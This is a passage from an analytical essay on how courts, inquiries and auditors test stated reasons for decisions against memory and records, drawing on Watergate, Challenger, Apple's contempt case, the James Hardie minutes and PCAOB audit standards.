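The delay before questioning is probably the biggest difference between the laboratory and the courtroom. Most of the experimenters asked their questions within minutes, whereas a lawyer may ask years later, when memories can have changed. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, cited by Nisbett and Wilson, students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion as the old one. Students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. An official who has spent a year defending a policy may similarly remember, sincerely, having believed in it from the start.

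### John Dean and the tapes

Researchers can rarely check testimony about important decisions against a recording, but the Watergate scandal gave them a chance. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former White House counsel, told a Senate committee how the administration had covered up its links to a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. He recounted conversations in such detail that some reporters called him a human tape recorder. The committee did not yet know that Nixon had secretly taped his meetings.

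In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. Dean testified that Nixon greeted him on 15 September 1972 by saying that Bob Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him posted on Dean's work. Dean also remembered warning that the matter might one day unravel. Neither remark is in the transcript, and Neisser found that hardly a word of Dean's account was true. Dean's account of the meeting of 21 March 1973 was more accurate, especially for the part in which he delivered a prepared report. But he dated a discussion of raising a million dollars for the burglars eight days too early.

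Dean was nevertheless right on the most important point, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and took part in it. Neisser thought Dean had remembered what many conversations had in common and presented it as the content of particular ones. Neisser also noticed that Dean remembered his own role as larger than it was.

People may remember an organisation's reasons in the same way. Someone who sat through months of discussion may remember correctly that cost dominated it, yet place the decisive remark in the wrong meeting or attribute it to the wrong person. Such a mistake does not show that she is wrong about cost, and a vivid account of one conversation is not a reason to trust her about the rest. Dean's testimony is only one case, though, and without the tapes nobody could have told which parts of it to believe.

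### Honest mistakes and lies

A witness can give a false reason for her decision because she never knew the true one, because her memory has changed, or because she is lying. Judges often have to decide which, because they can infer little about the rest of her evidence from an honest mistake, whereas a lie may suggest that she has something to hide.

In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a lecture to commercial barristers, the English Court of Appeal judge Popplewell (2023) said that in his experience mistakes are much more common than lies. He divided memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and described how each can go wrong without the witness realising.

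Encoding is how information first enters memory. In a 1999 experiment, people counted the passes as a group of students played with a ball, and half of them failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A judge who assumes that nobody could miss something so obvious may think an honest witness is lying. People also hear what they expect. Someone who goes into a meeting hoping for an agreement may hear an ambiguous remark as consent.

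Over time, people forget details and fill the gaps with what they assume must have happened. A witness who says she "would never have done that" may be drawing on her idea of herself, not a memory. Most of the forgetting happens early. Popplewell cited research on memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that people forgot rapidly in the first year and little changed over the next nine. An investigator who wants to know why people made a decision should therefore ask within weeks. If a year has passed, another few months will make little difference.

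Recalling a memory can alter it too. In a 1974 experiment, people who had watched a film of a car crash estimated higher speeds if the question said that the cars had "smashed into" each other instead of "hit". About a third of those who heard "smashed" also remembered broken glass, although there was none. Popplewell thought that preparing witnesses for trial carries the same risk, because lawyers question them, show them documents, and polish their statements through several drafts. In one survey of lawyers in England's business courts, most thought that written statements failed to reflect the witness's own evidence.

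Agreement between witnesses may then be weak evidence. If five employees refresh their memories from the same memo, they can all sincerely repeat its mistake. An auditor could reduce this risk by asking each person for her own account before showing her any documents, and asking about details only afterwards. Popplewell noted that police interviewers use a similar order because free narrative is more accurate, while specific questions bring out more details.

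When he reread the law report for his lecture, he also found that he had some details wrong in a story he had told for forty years about a ship called the *Zinovia*.

Lies are easier to establish when they concern an event rather than how much a reason mattered. A manager can honestly overestimate how much a consultant's report influenced her, but she is less likely to be mistaken about whether she read it before she decided, particularly if it arrived six months after the decision. A wrong date alone still proves little, as Dean's testimony shows. Lying is a more likely explanation if the false account helps the witness, concerns something she is unlikely to have forgotten, and comes with attempts to withhold the documents that would correct it.

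### What English judges made of the research

*Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), the case Lord Kerr quoted in the dispute over the Chagos marine reserve, is the best-known attempt to turn this psychology into advice for judges. A Portuguese investment company claimed the bank had given it bad advice. Mr Justice Leggatt advised judges in commercial trials to place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and to base their findings on documents and known or probable facts. He thought memories of past beliefs were especially unreliable because people revise them to fit what they believe now, as the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment did.

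Leggatt still thought cross-examination was useful, largely for testing the documents and revealing a witness's personality, motives and working practices. For example, a barrister can ask who normally drafted the minutes, or why a memo leaves out a risk that its author had raised the day before. The answers can help a judge interpret the file even if nobody remembers what was said at the meeting and the decision-maker's account of her own motives is unreliable.

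Some judges treated the advice in *Gestmin* as a rule, and the Court of Appeal corrected them in *Kogan v Martin* (2019). Julia Kogan, an opera singer, said she had helped her former partner, Nicholas Martin, write the screenplay of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge relied on *Gestmin* and found that Martin was the sole author. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that *Gestmin* had not laid down a general principle and that judges must make their findings on all the evidence, including what witnesses remember. A couple who discuss a script at home do not leave the kind of records that a bank does. The second trial judge found that Kogan was a joint author and gave her a 20 per cent share.

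Popplewell did not wholly agree with *Gestmin* either. He pointed out that if someone misunderstands a meeting, her note of it will contain the same mistake. A manager can make matters worse by asking an employee to write up the meeting "in which the other side gave their agreement". He was also wary of relying on what seems probable. After a 44-day trial, the judge found that the owners of the *Zinovia* had not sunk the ship for the insurance, though it looked as if they had. It had run aground on a calm, clear night in front of a lighthouse, with an unqualified officer on the bridge, and the salvors said that they had found its seacocks open. But the three people on the bridge had no common language, and nobody had understood the lookout's warnings.

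A note written soon after a decision can be wrong, but it has an advantage over memory. Its author's later loyalties and knowledge of the dispute can change her memory until she gives evidence, and preparing her for trial may change it further, but none of this changes what she wrote. A note written before anyone expected a dispute therefore deserves more weight than the same person's recollection years later, unless she had some other reason to slant the note.

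Popplewell argued more convincingly that commercial disputes with clear documents often settle, so those that reach trial tend to be ones in which the documents are ambiguous or don't address the issue. This is often the case in disputes about reasons, because minutes may record the outcome of a discussion but not the argument that persuaded people. A judge who ignored recollection in such a case would have to guess what was probable. Popplewell thought human memory "remarkably accurate" in general, and agreed with recent research suggesting that courts had become too ready to dismiss it.

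The *Gestmin* approach is therefore most useful when an organisation writes a lot down and its witnesses have an interest in the outcome. An American case about Apple shows what the approach can achieve in those conditions.

### Apple's reasons for its commission

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of its App Store. Apple kept 30 per cent of what users spent on digital goods inside apps, and it did not let developers direct users to other ways of paying. In 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal trial judge in Northern California, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links to those alternatives. After its appeals failed, Apple permitted the links in January 2024, but it charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on what customers bought within seven days of following one, and it restricted the links' design and wording.

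Epic complained that Apple was evading the order. Apple replied that it had complied in good faith, and it relied on a report by a consulting firm, Analysis Group, to justify the commission. The judge heard seven witnesses over six days in May 2024 and came to suspect that their explanation was "reverse-engineered". She ordered Apple to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them but withdrew or lost most of these claims. In February 2025, she heard five witnesses over another three days.

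According to the documents described in the judgments reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), Apple considered two plans in May 2023. One would charge no commission but restrict the links, and the other would charge 27 per cent and lift most of the restrictions. Apple eventually adopted both the 27 per cent commission and the first plan's restrictions.

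Apple had set the commission at 27 per cent by subtracting three points from its usual rate for the cost of processing payments. On a $10 purchase, a developer who used a link would save 30 cents in commission but would pay someone else more than 30 cents to process the payment. Apple believed the discount was too small for many developers to use the links. It had also studied how many customers would give up during the extra steps, and at what point a developer would lose more from using a link than it saved.

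The dates also counted against Apple. The record suggested that it had picked the rate in July 2023, but the consultants' report was dated January 2024. The judge called Apple's reliance on the report "a sham". A report obtained after a decision may still show that the decision was reasonable, but it cannot have been the reason for it. Judge Lin used dates in the same way to rule out Dario Amodei's leaked memo as a reason for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

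In her order of 30 April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the internal documents stood "in stark contrast" to Apple's initial testimony. She found that Apple had chosen the most anticompetitive option at every turn to protect its revenue, and that its vice-president of finance, Alex Roman, had "outright lied under oath". She held Apple in civil contempt and referred the company and one of its officers to federal prosecutors for investigation. The referral is not a finding of criminal guilt.

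The documents also showed a disagreement that no official statement of Apple's reasons would have revealed. Phillip Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for complying with the order. According to the judge, the chief executive, Tim Cook, ignored Schiller and let the chief financial officer and his team persuade him otherwise. Knowing about the disagreement helped to identify Apple's actual reason. In the census case, the documents discredited Secretary Ross's stated reason but didn't establish his actual one.

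Testimony still helped expose the pretext, because it committed Apple to an account that the judge could compare with the documents and gave her grounds to demand them. Witnesses who claim not to remember are harder to contradict, because messages alone cannot prove what someone remembers. Apple's communications director said she did not recall some messages she had sent a colleague while the first hearings were under way, and the judge did not find this convincing.

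A challenger to a federal agency could not easily have obtained the same evidence. The record rule did not apply to Apple, so the judge could question its executives about their decision without first finding a strong showing of bad faith. Even so, nine months passed between the two sets of hearings.

On appeal, Apple defended its motives by saying that it had openly notified the court of its plan, that Epic had not asked for more documents before the first hearings, and that a company may choose whichever option is best for its shareholders. The last argument has some merit, since wanting to protect revenue is neither dishonest nor unusual. Apple could also have wanted both to be paid for its technology and to discourage the links. But having both motives would not explain why it presented a report from January 2024 as the basis for a rate it had apparently chosen the previous July.

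The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling in December 2025. It found no clear error in the conclusion that Apple had acted in bad faith, though it noted that the judge had other grounds for contempt besides the consultants' report. However, it thought her ban on any commission went too far and sent that part of the order back to her.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether lower courts had applied the right standard for civil contempt. The trial judge refused to put off setting a commission in the meantime, and in August Apple asked the Supreme Court to step in. In its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026), Apple maintains that the commission was payment for the tools, technology and services it provides developers. Atkins (2026) reports in *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* that Epic told the justices in November that Apple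 had deliberately tried to get around the order.

The News International's *Apple vs Epic* says the hearing is on 11 January 2027. It describes the question as whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order whose text did not ban what the company did. The Department of Justice supports at least part of Apple's argument, but thinks some restrictions on links did justify a finding of contempt. Apple could win on the "spirit" question without the Court deciding whether Apple's witnesses told the truth.

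## When do records mislead?

The judge in the Apple case could test the company's explanation because its staff had written down their reasoning and she could order Apple to produce it. Investigators often lack such useful records. Perhaps nobody wrote down the conversation that settled a decision, or someone recorded it inaccurately. People also choose their words with future readers in mind, and sometimes delete what they have written or shield it from disclosure.

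### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold rings might seal too slowly, but the company later that night faxed NASA a recommendation to launch, signed by Joseph Kilminster, one of its vice-presidents.

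The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, relied largely on questioning the people involved to learn how Thiokol had reached its recommendation. At 8.45 p.m. on 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah began a teleconference with NASA staff at the Kennedy Space Center and the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster project. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Kilminster said that he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

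Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch over Thiokol's objections. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

The caucus lasted about half an hour, with all the lines on mute. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on an earlier cold flight. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. When they rejoined the call, Kilminster read out a case for launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether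 anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw the fax at about 5 a.m. He knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch, but Reinartz had told him that everyone now agreed. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He did not pass on what he knew. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported at the time that he thought the "reporting chain" did not require it. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

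Like the solicited letter in the census case, the fax was authentic but misleading about how its senders reached their position.

NASA's other paperwork was no more helpful. Before each flight, contractors and managers certified that the shuttle was ready. Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint on launches after O-ring damage in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. But the commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of readiness documents for Challenger. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, found one reason when he later went through the files. The booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its staff never entered it in the anomaly log. Someone who searched the log for O-ring problems would have found nothing, even though nobody had removed any entries.

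Thiokol's engineers, their managers and the NASA officials who had challenged them all agreed on the most important event, which was that the company first advised against launching. The charts the engineers had faxed to NASA confirmed it. Lund and several others also testified within about a month of the accident, while their memories were fresh.

They agreed less about how much pressure NASA had applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied it and said Thiokol itself had asked for the caucus. He accepted that he might have complained that a 53-degree limit could delay the launch until April, but he did not think the managers in Utah had heard him. Two Marshall managers also disagreed about a preliminary call that evening. One thought Thiokol had recommended a delay, while Reinartz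 thought it had only raised questions. A recording of the calls would have settled these disagreements.

It might not have settled why Thiokol changed its mind. Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Lund said that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night the managers tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. He said he noticed the reversal only several days later. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had given way at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund and the commission may both be right, since managers anxious to please a customer would more readily accept the customer's view of who had to prove what.

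In one instance the records showed that testimony was wrong. Mulloy said that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring concerns and that the commission would find them in the readiness reviews. The commission checked the reviews for Challenger and found no mention of the concerns.

### The James Hardie minutes

The Challenger fax left out a disagreement, but it stated Thiokol's final position. Sometimes people dispute whether a recorded event happened at all. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012), a High Court of Australia case, company directors claimed that their own minutes were wrong.

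James Hardie, a building-products group, had two subsidiaries that used to make asbestos products. On 15 February 2001 its board decided to separate them from the rest of the group and set up a foundation to compensate the people they had harmed. The next day the company incorrectly told the stock exchange that the foundation had enough money for all the legitimate claims it anticipated. In 2007 Australia's corporate regulator sued seven non-executive directors and the company secretary, among others, alleging that the board had approved a misleading draft of the announcement.

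According to the minutes, the chairman tabled an announcement, and the board resolved to approve it and send it to the exchange. The board confirmed the minutes as correct in April 2001, but the directors later denied that they had approved any announcement. Eight people who had attended the meeting gave evidence at the trial, more than seven years later, and none claimed to remember specifically whether the board had seen or approved a draft.

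The minutes described some events in the wrong order, misdated a shareholder's notice, and put the present value of James Hardie's contribution to the foundation at A$65 million instead of A$72 million. More worryingly, the company's solicitors had started drafting the minutes before the meeting, and their draft of 7 February already included the resolution approving the announcement. Managers also altered the announcement after the board had supposedly approved it. The New South Wales Court of Appeal thought the minutes unreliable and ruled for the directors.

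The High Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that the minutes were the closest record in time to the meeting, and that an error about one matter did not prove an error about another. Someone had also removed some resolutions from the lawyers' draft and reordered others after the meeting, so the draft had not gone straight into the minute book. The changes to the announcement mostly affected its wording and left the misleading claims intact. No director had protested when the company published it, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that they would never have approved such a statement. The directors had also confirmed the minutes in April. One explained that he never read board minutes, and others said that they had not read these carefully enough.

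The directors' failure to read the minutes helps their case more than the judges allowed. If lawyers write a resolution into the draft minutes in advance and nobody checks the draft afterwards, the resolution will appear in the final minutes whether or not the board passed it, so the minutes are weak evidence that it did. The later revisions reduce this problem but do not remove it, because whoever made them may have paid little attention to the announcement.

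But other documents supported the minutes. On the morning of the meeting, the company's head of corporate affairs emailed a revised announcement to a colleague, describing it as "the version I will take to the Bd meeting". The regulator later obtained copies of that version from the company's solicitors and from a shareholder associated with two of the directors. Managers had started replacing it with newer drafts within hours, so the simplest explanation for the copies is that someone handed them out at the meeting. Together, this evidence makes the High Court's conclusion convincing, though the minutes alone would not have.

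The dispute was about whether the board had approved an announcement, but minutes are often worse evidence of a board's reasons than of its decisions. At its January meeting, the James Hardie board rejected management's first plan for funding the foundation. According to the minutes, the chairman only noted that the idea "appeared to have some merit" and that funding needed more work. The minutes do not show that the directors rejected the plan because they wanted enough money for future claims.

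An attachment to the February board papers warned that the company could not give outsiders "any certainty" that the money would cover all future claims, and called this the company's "central communications conundrum". That warning is better evidence of what management knew than the confident announcement that followed.

### Writing for an audience

Judges often value internal documents because the people writing them were not addressing a court. In a 2019 case quoted by 33 Bedford Row, a set of barristers' chambers, Lord Justice Males wrote that emails and instant messages tend to be where "a witness's guard is down". The chambers warns that people can start building a defence almost immediately after something goes wrong. A document from the time may therefore be as self-serving as later testimony.

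The US Federal Reserve provided an unusually good test of how people speak when they expect an audience. Staff taped meetings of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, as Congress pressed the Fed to be more open, members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts for years. The Fed then agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought no verbatim record would survive with what they said once they expected their words to be published.

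Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to identify when members voiced disagreement with Chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. Members became less willing to do so after 1993. Formal votes would have been a poorer measure because a member may argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 does not isolate the effect of publication, because the economy and the committee's membership also changed. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) reasoned that publication should affect newer members more than established ones, because newer members had more to gain or lose from their reputations. They therefore compared changes in the two groups' behaviour over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced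 both equally. They used an algorithm to sort members' words into topics, then measured how many topics each member raised and how closely those topics followed Greenspan's.

The results supported predictions of two opposing effects. One is that people prepare better when others can judge their work, which economists call discipline. Newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. The other is that people avoid standing out, which economists call conformity. Newer members joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects when the committee discussed what it should do. The researchers also measured how much each member's topics influenced what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential by this measure, and the researchers concluded that discipline had the larger effect.

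That is encouraging about the quality of the committee's discussions, but less encouraging for anyone using the transcripts to find out why the committee acted. When nobody objects in a meeting after 1993, that is weaker evidence that nobody had objections than it would have been before. The figures a member cites may have persuaded her, or she may have gathered them to look well prepared.

These studies give some support to the courts' fear that officials will be less candid if outsiders can read their advice. They also suggest that officials may prepare more thoroughly. The effect on ordinary officials could be smaller, because the Fed publishes every transcript, whereas most internal emails never reach a court. Reviewers at an AI company who expect a regulator to read their comments might similarly prepare better but censor themselves.

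### Google's missing chats

Organisations can also prevent others from reading what their staff have written. Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020. Google had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it let employees decide which chats to keep. Its internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee had switched on the history. In some of the surviving messages, employees reminded each other to switch the history off or to discuss sensitive subjects elsewhere.

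James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he ordered it to pay some of its opponents' legal costs. At the trial that December, he told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. They found for Epic, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered.

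Two other judges criticised Google but imposed no sanction over the chats. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, was taken aback by how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share" that might interest competition lawyers, and encouraged them to bring lawyers into sensitive conversations, which can make an ordinary business email look like a request for legal advice and so protect it from disclosure. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, ruling against Google over advertising technology, wrote that its treatment of chats and its misuse of legal privilege might well deserve sanctions. Both judges had enough other evidence to find that Google had broken the law, so neither needed to draw conclusions from the missing records.

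These practices damage the record in different ways. A court can reject a claim of privilege, as happened to Apple. A deleted chat is lost unless another copy exists. Advice to avoid revealing words is harder to detect, because it leaves a complete set of documents without those words.

### When does a missing document count against its owner?

In the English case *Wetton v Ahmed* (2011), Lady Justice Arden said that a judge may draw an adverse inference from a document's absence only if the judge is satisfied that the document would probably have existed if the witness's story were true, and that the party relying on the story is responsible for not producing it. For example, if a manager says she halted a project after receiving a written warning, her company should normally be able to produce the warning. But the absence of a memo proves very little if she says someone warned her in a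 corridor.

What a missing document suggests about its contents also depends on how it went missing. Suppose an auditor thinks missing minutes are equally likely to have been damaging or harmless, before considering that damaging minutes disappear 20 per cent of the time and harmless ones 2 per cent. The probability that the missing minutes were damaging is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91 per cent. But if a computer deletes every chat after 24 hours, damaging and harmless chats are equally likely to disappear, so a chat's deletion should not change her estimate of whether it was damaging.

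Some documents in the James Hardie case were missing because of innocent routines. The company had no copy of the draft announcement in its own files because it destroyed all versions except the final one. Most directors who testified did not keep their board papers, so the absence of the draft from their files was poor evidence that they had never received it.

A company may, however, choose automatic deletion because it expects some messages to be damaging, or an employee may turn off message history just before raising a sensitive subject. Either choice is evidence of what people wanted to hide, even if the deletion itself is not. US federal law reflects this distinction. When a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of that evidence may a judge tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavorable to it. If the party was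 only careless, the judge may still order other measures to make up for the loss.

Courts treat missing witnesses similarly. The regulator in *Hellicar* did not call David Robb, the solicitor who had supervised the drafting of the minutes and attended the meeting. The New South Wales court thought this weakened the regulator's case. The High Court of Australia disagreed, because nothing suggested that Robb would have said the minutes drafted under his supervision were false. The most anyone could infer was that he had no independent memory of the meeting. The High Court also refused to discount the regulator's other evidence by an unspecified amount, which the judges thought looked like an attempt to punish the regulator.

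The court contrasted this with *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), in which one driver died in a collision and the surviving driver did not testify. The jury could be more confident in any inference against the survivor that the other evidence already supported, since he could presumably have explained what happened, but it could not use his silence to fill gaps in that evidence.

An adverse inference is most useful when an investigator already has some evidence of a particular reason. If emails suggest that a company launched a product to beat a rival, and its managers then destroyed the minutes of the launch meeting, the investigator can be more confident that beating the rival was a reason for the launch.

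### What interviews can repair

Interviews are most useful when nobody recorded the decisive conversation. Several people at Thiokol could describe the caucus, so an investigator could compare their accounts. Even so, witnesses who agreed about the main events disagreed about the reason for the decision.

An interview can also correct inaccurate minutes if people still remember the meeting. After seven years, the James Hardie witnesses could not say whether the board had seen the announcement, but some directors could still explain how carelessly they had confirmed the minutes.

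Guarded writing is harder to remedy. Someone who left an objection out of an email may mention it in a private interview, especially if she has left the organisation. She is less likely to do so if her employer's lawyer is in the room or she expects the transcript to become public, because she has the same reasons for caution as when she wrote the email.

Interviews are least useful for replacing deleted messages. Employees can say who took part in a chat and whether they turned off the chat history, which may help to justify an adverse inference. But the people who know what the messages said may be the ones who chose to delete them. An investigator should first look for copies held by others, such as the solicitors and the shareholder who still had James Hardie's draft.

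## What do financial auditors and company law accept as proof?

Financial auditors use both interviews and records in every audit, and they follow written rules on how much weight to give each. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that do them. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under both sets of rules, auditors may question managers but may not rely on their answers alone. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also start from documents when shareholders accuse directors of ignoring a danger.

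### Why asking is not enough

Auditors judge evidence partly by where it came from. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, a knowledgeable outsider is generally a more reliable source than the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly. An auditor who wants to know whether a customer owes $2 million would therefore rather ask the customer than the company's sales manager.

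The international equivalent, ISA 500, also ranks documents above oral evidence. For example, a written record of a meeting made at the time is more reliable than what someone says about the meeting afterwards. This resembles the advice to judges in *Gestmin*, though the auditors' version is only a generalisation. The PCAOB's list has no such item, but under a note to paragraph .17, an auditor cannot conclude that a *control* (a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors) works just by asking employees about it. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

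A recent amendment requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them, which looks independent even though the company has handled it. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). For example, if the company forwards a customer's order, the auditor must find out how the company received it and either test whether anyone changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes.

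At the end of an audit, managers give the auditor a signed letter of *written representations*, which are statements of fact. Under AS 2805, one of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, they normally confirm, among other things, that they have handed over complete minutes of board meetings and know of no undisclosed side agreements. The letter supplements the auditor's other work but cannot replace it. If other evidence contradicts a statement in the letter, the auditor must investigate and consider whether she can still trust what the same managers told her about other matters. Like the testimony in the Apple case, the letter commits people to an account that someone can check.

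Auditors sometimes have to rely on a manager's statement of intent. The PCAOB's *AU Section 333*, which AS 2805 replaced, gives the example of a company that plans to close a line of business. If the auditor cannot find enough other evidence of the plan, she obtains a written representation as evidence of management's intent. Under AS 2501, a separate standard on accounting estimates, she tests such claims by considering whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past, what its budgets and minutes show, what reasons it gives and whether it could afford to do what it says.

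This is the closest the standards come to testing an organisation's reasons, but it concerns the future. If the company has not closed the business a year later, the auditor will know that something was wrong with the claim or the plan changed. No later event can so directly test a manager's account of why she made a past decision.

### What auditors must keep in their own files

The PCAOB is equally strict about auditors' accounts of their own work. Suppose an inspector finds no evidence in the file that an auditor counted a warehouse's stock. Under *AS 1215*, the auditor cannot prove the count just by saying that she did it. She needs "persuasive other evidence", and an oral explanation may only clarify something in writing. In *Auditing Standard No. 3*, which introduced the documentation rules, the board said one reason for them was that oral explanations take time and are "sometimes inaccurate".

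Auditors now have to assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report, instead of 45, which leaves less time to improve it afterwards. After that they may not delete anything, and if they add material they must record who added it, when and why. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 rewords the paragraph on missing documentation without changing the rule about oral explanations.

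The file must also contain information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions on significant matters, and records of disagreements within the team. An auditor who disagrees with the final conclusion should document that. In *Blue Mountains*, the Forest Service could leave its internal debate out of the record, but an audit firm that did the same would break its profession's rules. A file kept this way would have preserved the two different objections raised on the AI release committee.

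The international standards mostly agree with the American ones, with a few differences in strictness.

| | PCAOB | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Is questioning employees enough to show that a control works? | No (AS 1105, paragraph .17) | Ordinarily not (ISA 500) |
| Can an auditor's oral explanation replace missing documentation? | No, but it can clarify other written evidence (AS 1215, paragraph .09) | No, but it can clarify what is in the file (ISA 230) |
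| What if management refuses to sign the letter? | The auditor ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws, but may sometimes give a qualified opinion (AS 2805, paragraph .13) | The auditor must give no opinion if the refusal covers management's core responsibilities (ISA 580) |
| When must the file be complete? | 14 days after the report's release (AS 1215, paragraph .15) | Ordinarily within 60 days of the report's date (ISA 230) |

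ISA 500 is likely to change. The IAASB (2026) proposed revisions in August, partly to take account of new technology, and aims to finish them in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

### One control from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer lets customers pay 60 days after delivery. Before staff ship an order worth more than $100,000, the credit manager must check the customer's finances against the company's credit policy and approve the sale. If she approves customers who cannot pay, the company's accounts will include money it will never collect.

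An auditor often starts with a walkthrough, following one order from the customer's first request to its entry in the accounts and questioning staff along the way. She then tests whether a control works in practice. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking questions, watching people work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control.

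When the auditor asks, the credit manager says that she reads every customer's accounts and turns down about one order in ten. Her answer helps the auditor understand how the control should work and where to look for problems, such as in orders approved while she is on holiday. But she may be describing the policy she was taught rather than what she actually does. If she adds that she never lets the sales team influence her, the auditor has only her statement as evidence.

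Next, the auditor watches her approve three orders. The manager clearly knows how to do the check, but she knows the auditor is watching, and the auditor learns nothing about what she does on the last evening of the quarter, when the sales team is short of its target.

The auditor then inspects 25 past orders. She should choose them from the list of shipments, because the list of approvals would not include an order that nobody approved. For each order, she looks for the manager's approval and compares its date with the shipment date, because an approval dated after the goods left cannot have been the reason they left.

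The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warns that a sign-off by itself shows little or nothing about whether a review was effective. The auditor also needs to see what the reviewer investigated and concluded, for example in a note where the reviewer asked why a customer's debts had doubled. Auditors can also miss violations when they check only a sample of records. If one order in twenty broke the rules, a random sample of 25 orders would contain no violations about 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). With 60 orders, that falls to about 5 per cent.

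Finally, the auditor repeats the check herself. She applies the policy to a customer's accounts as they stood on the day of the approval and compares her result with the manager's. If the customer plainly failed the policy, the control did not work on that occasion, even if the form is signed.

If the customer passed, the auditor has established that the approval was justified, but not why the manager gave it. The manager may have approved the order as a favour to the sales director without opening the accounts. For most purposes a financial auditor can ignore this, because the customer will pay either way. Someone investigating the reason for the decision cannot, because the approval would match the policy whether the manager was following it or doing a favour.

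Repeated decisions can reveal more. If the manager approves credit for borderline customers in the last week of each quarter but rejects similar customers in other weeks, sales targets have probably influenced her. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices per person to estimate what people valued in a home, and an auditor may have that many credit approvals to compare. The auditor couldn't make this comparison if the company had made only one such decision.

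Auditors must assess some attitudes, including whether management's philosophy and operating style encourage reliable reporting. The PCAOB accepts that documents showing this may not exist, in which case auditors can combine questions with observation and less formal documents. The standards therefore do not treat every missing document as suspicious. Similarly, English law allows an adverse inference from a missing document only if the document would probably have existed.

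### What silent minutes can prove

Delaware judges often have to decide what directors knew, and whether they tried to find out, before anyone has testified. A shareholder who sues directors on the company's behalf must allege specific facts to keep the judge from dismissing the case at the outset. The judge assumes those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in her favour.

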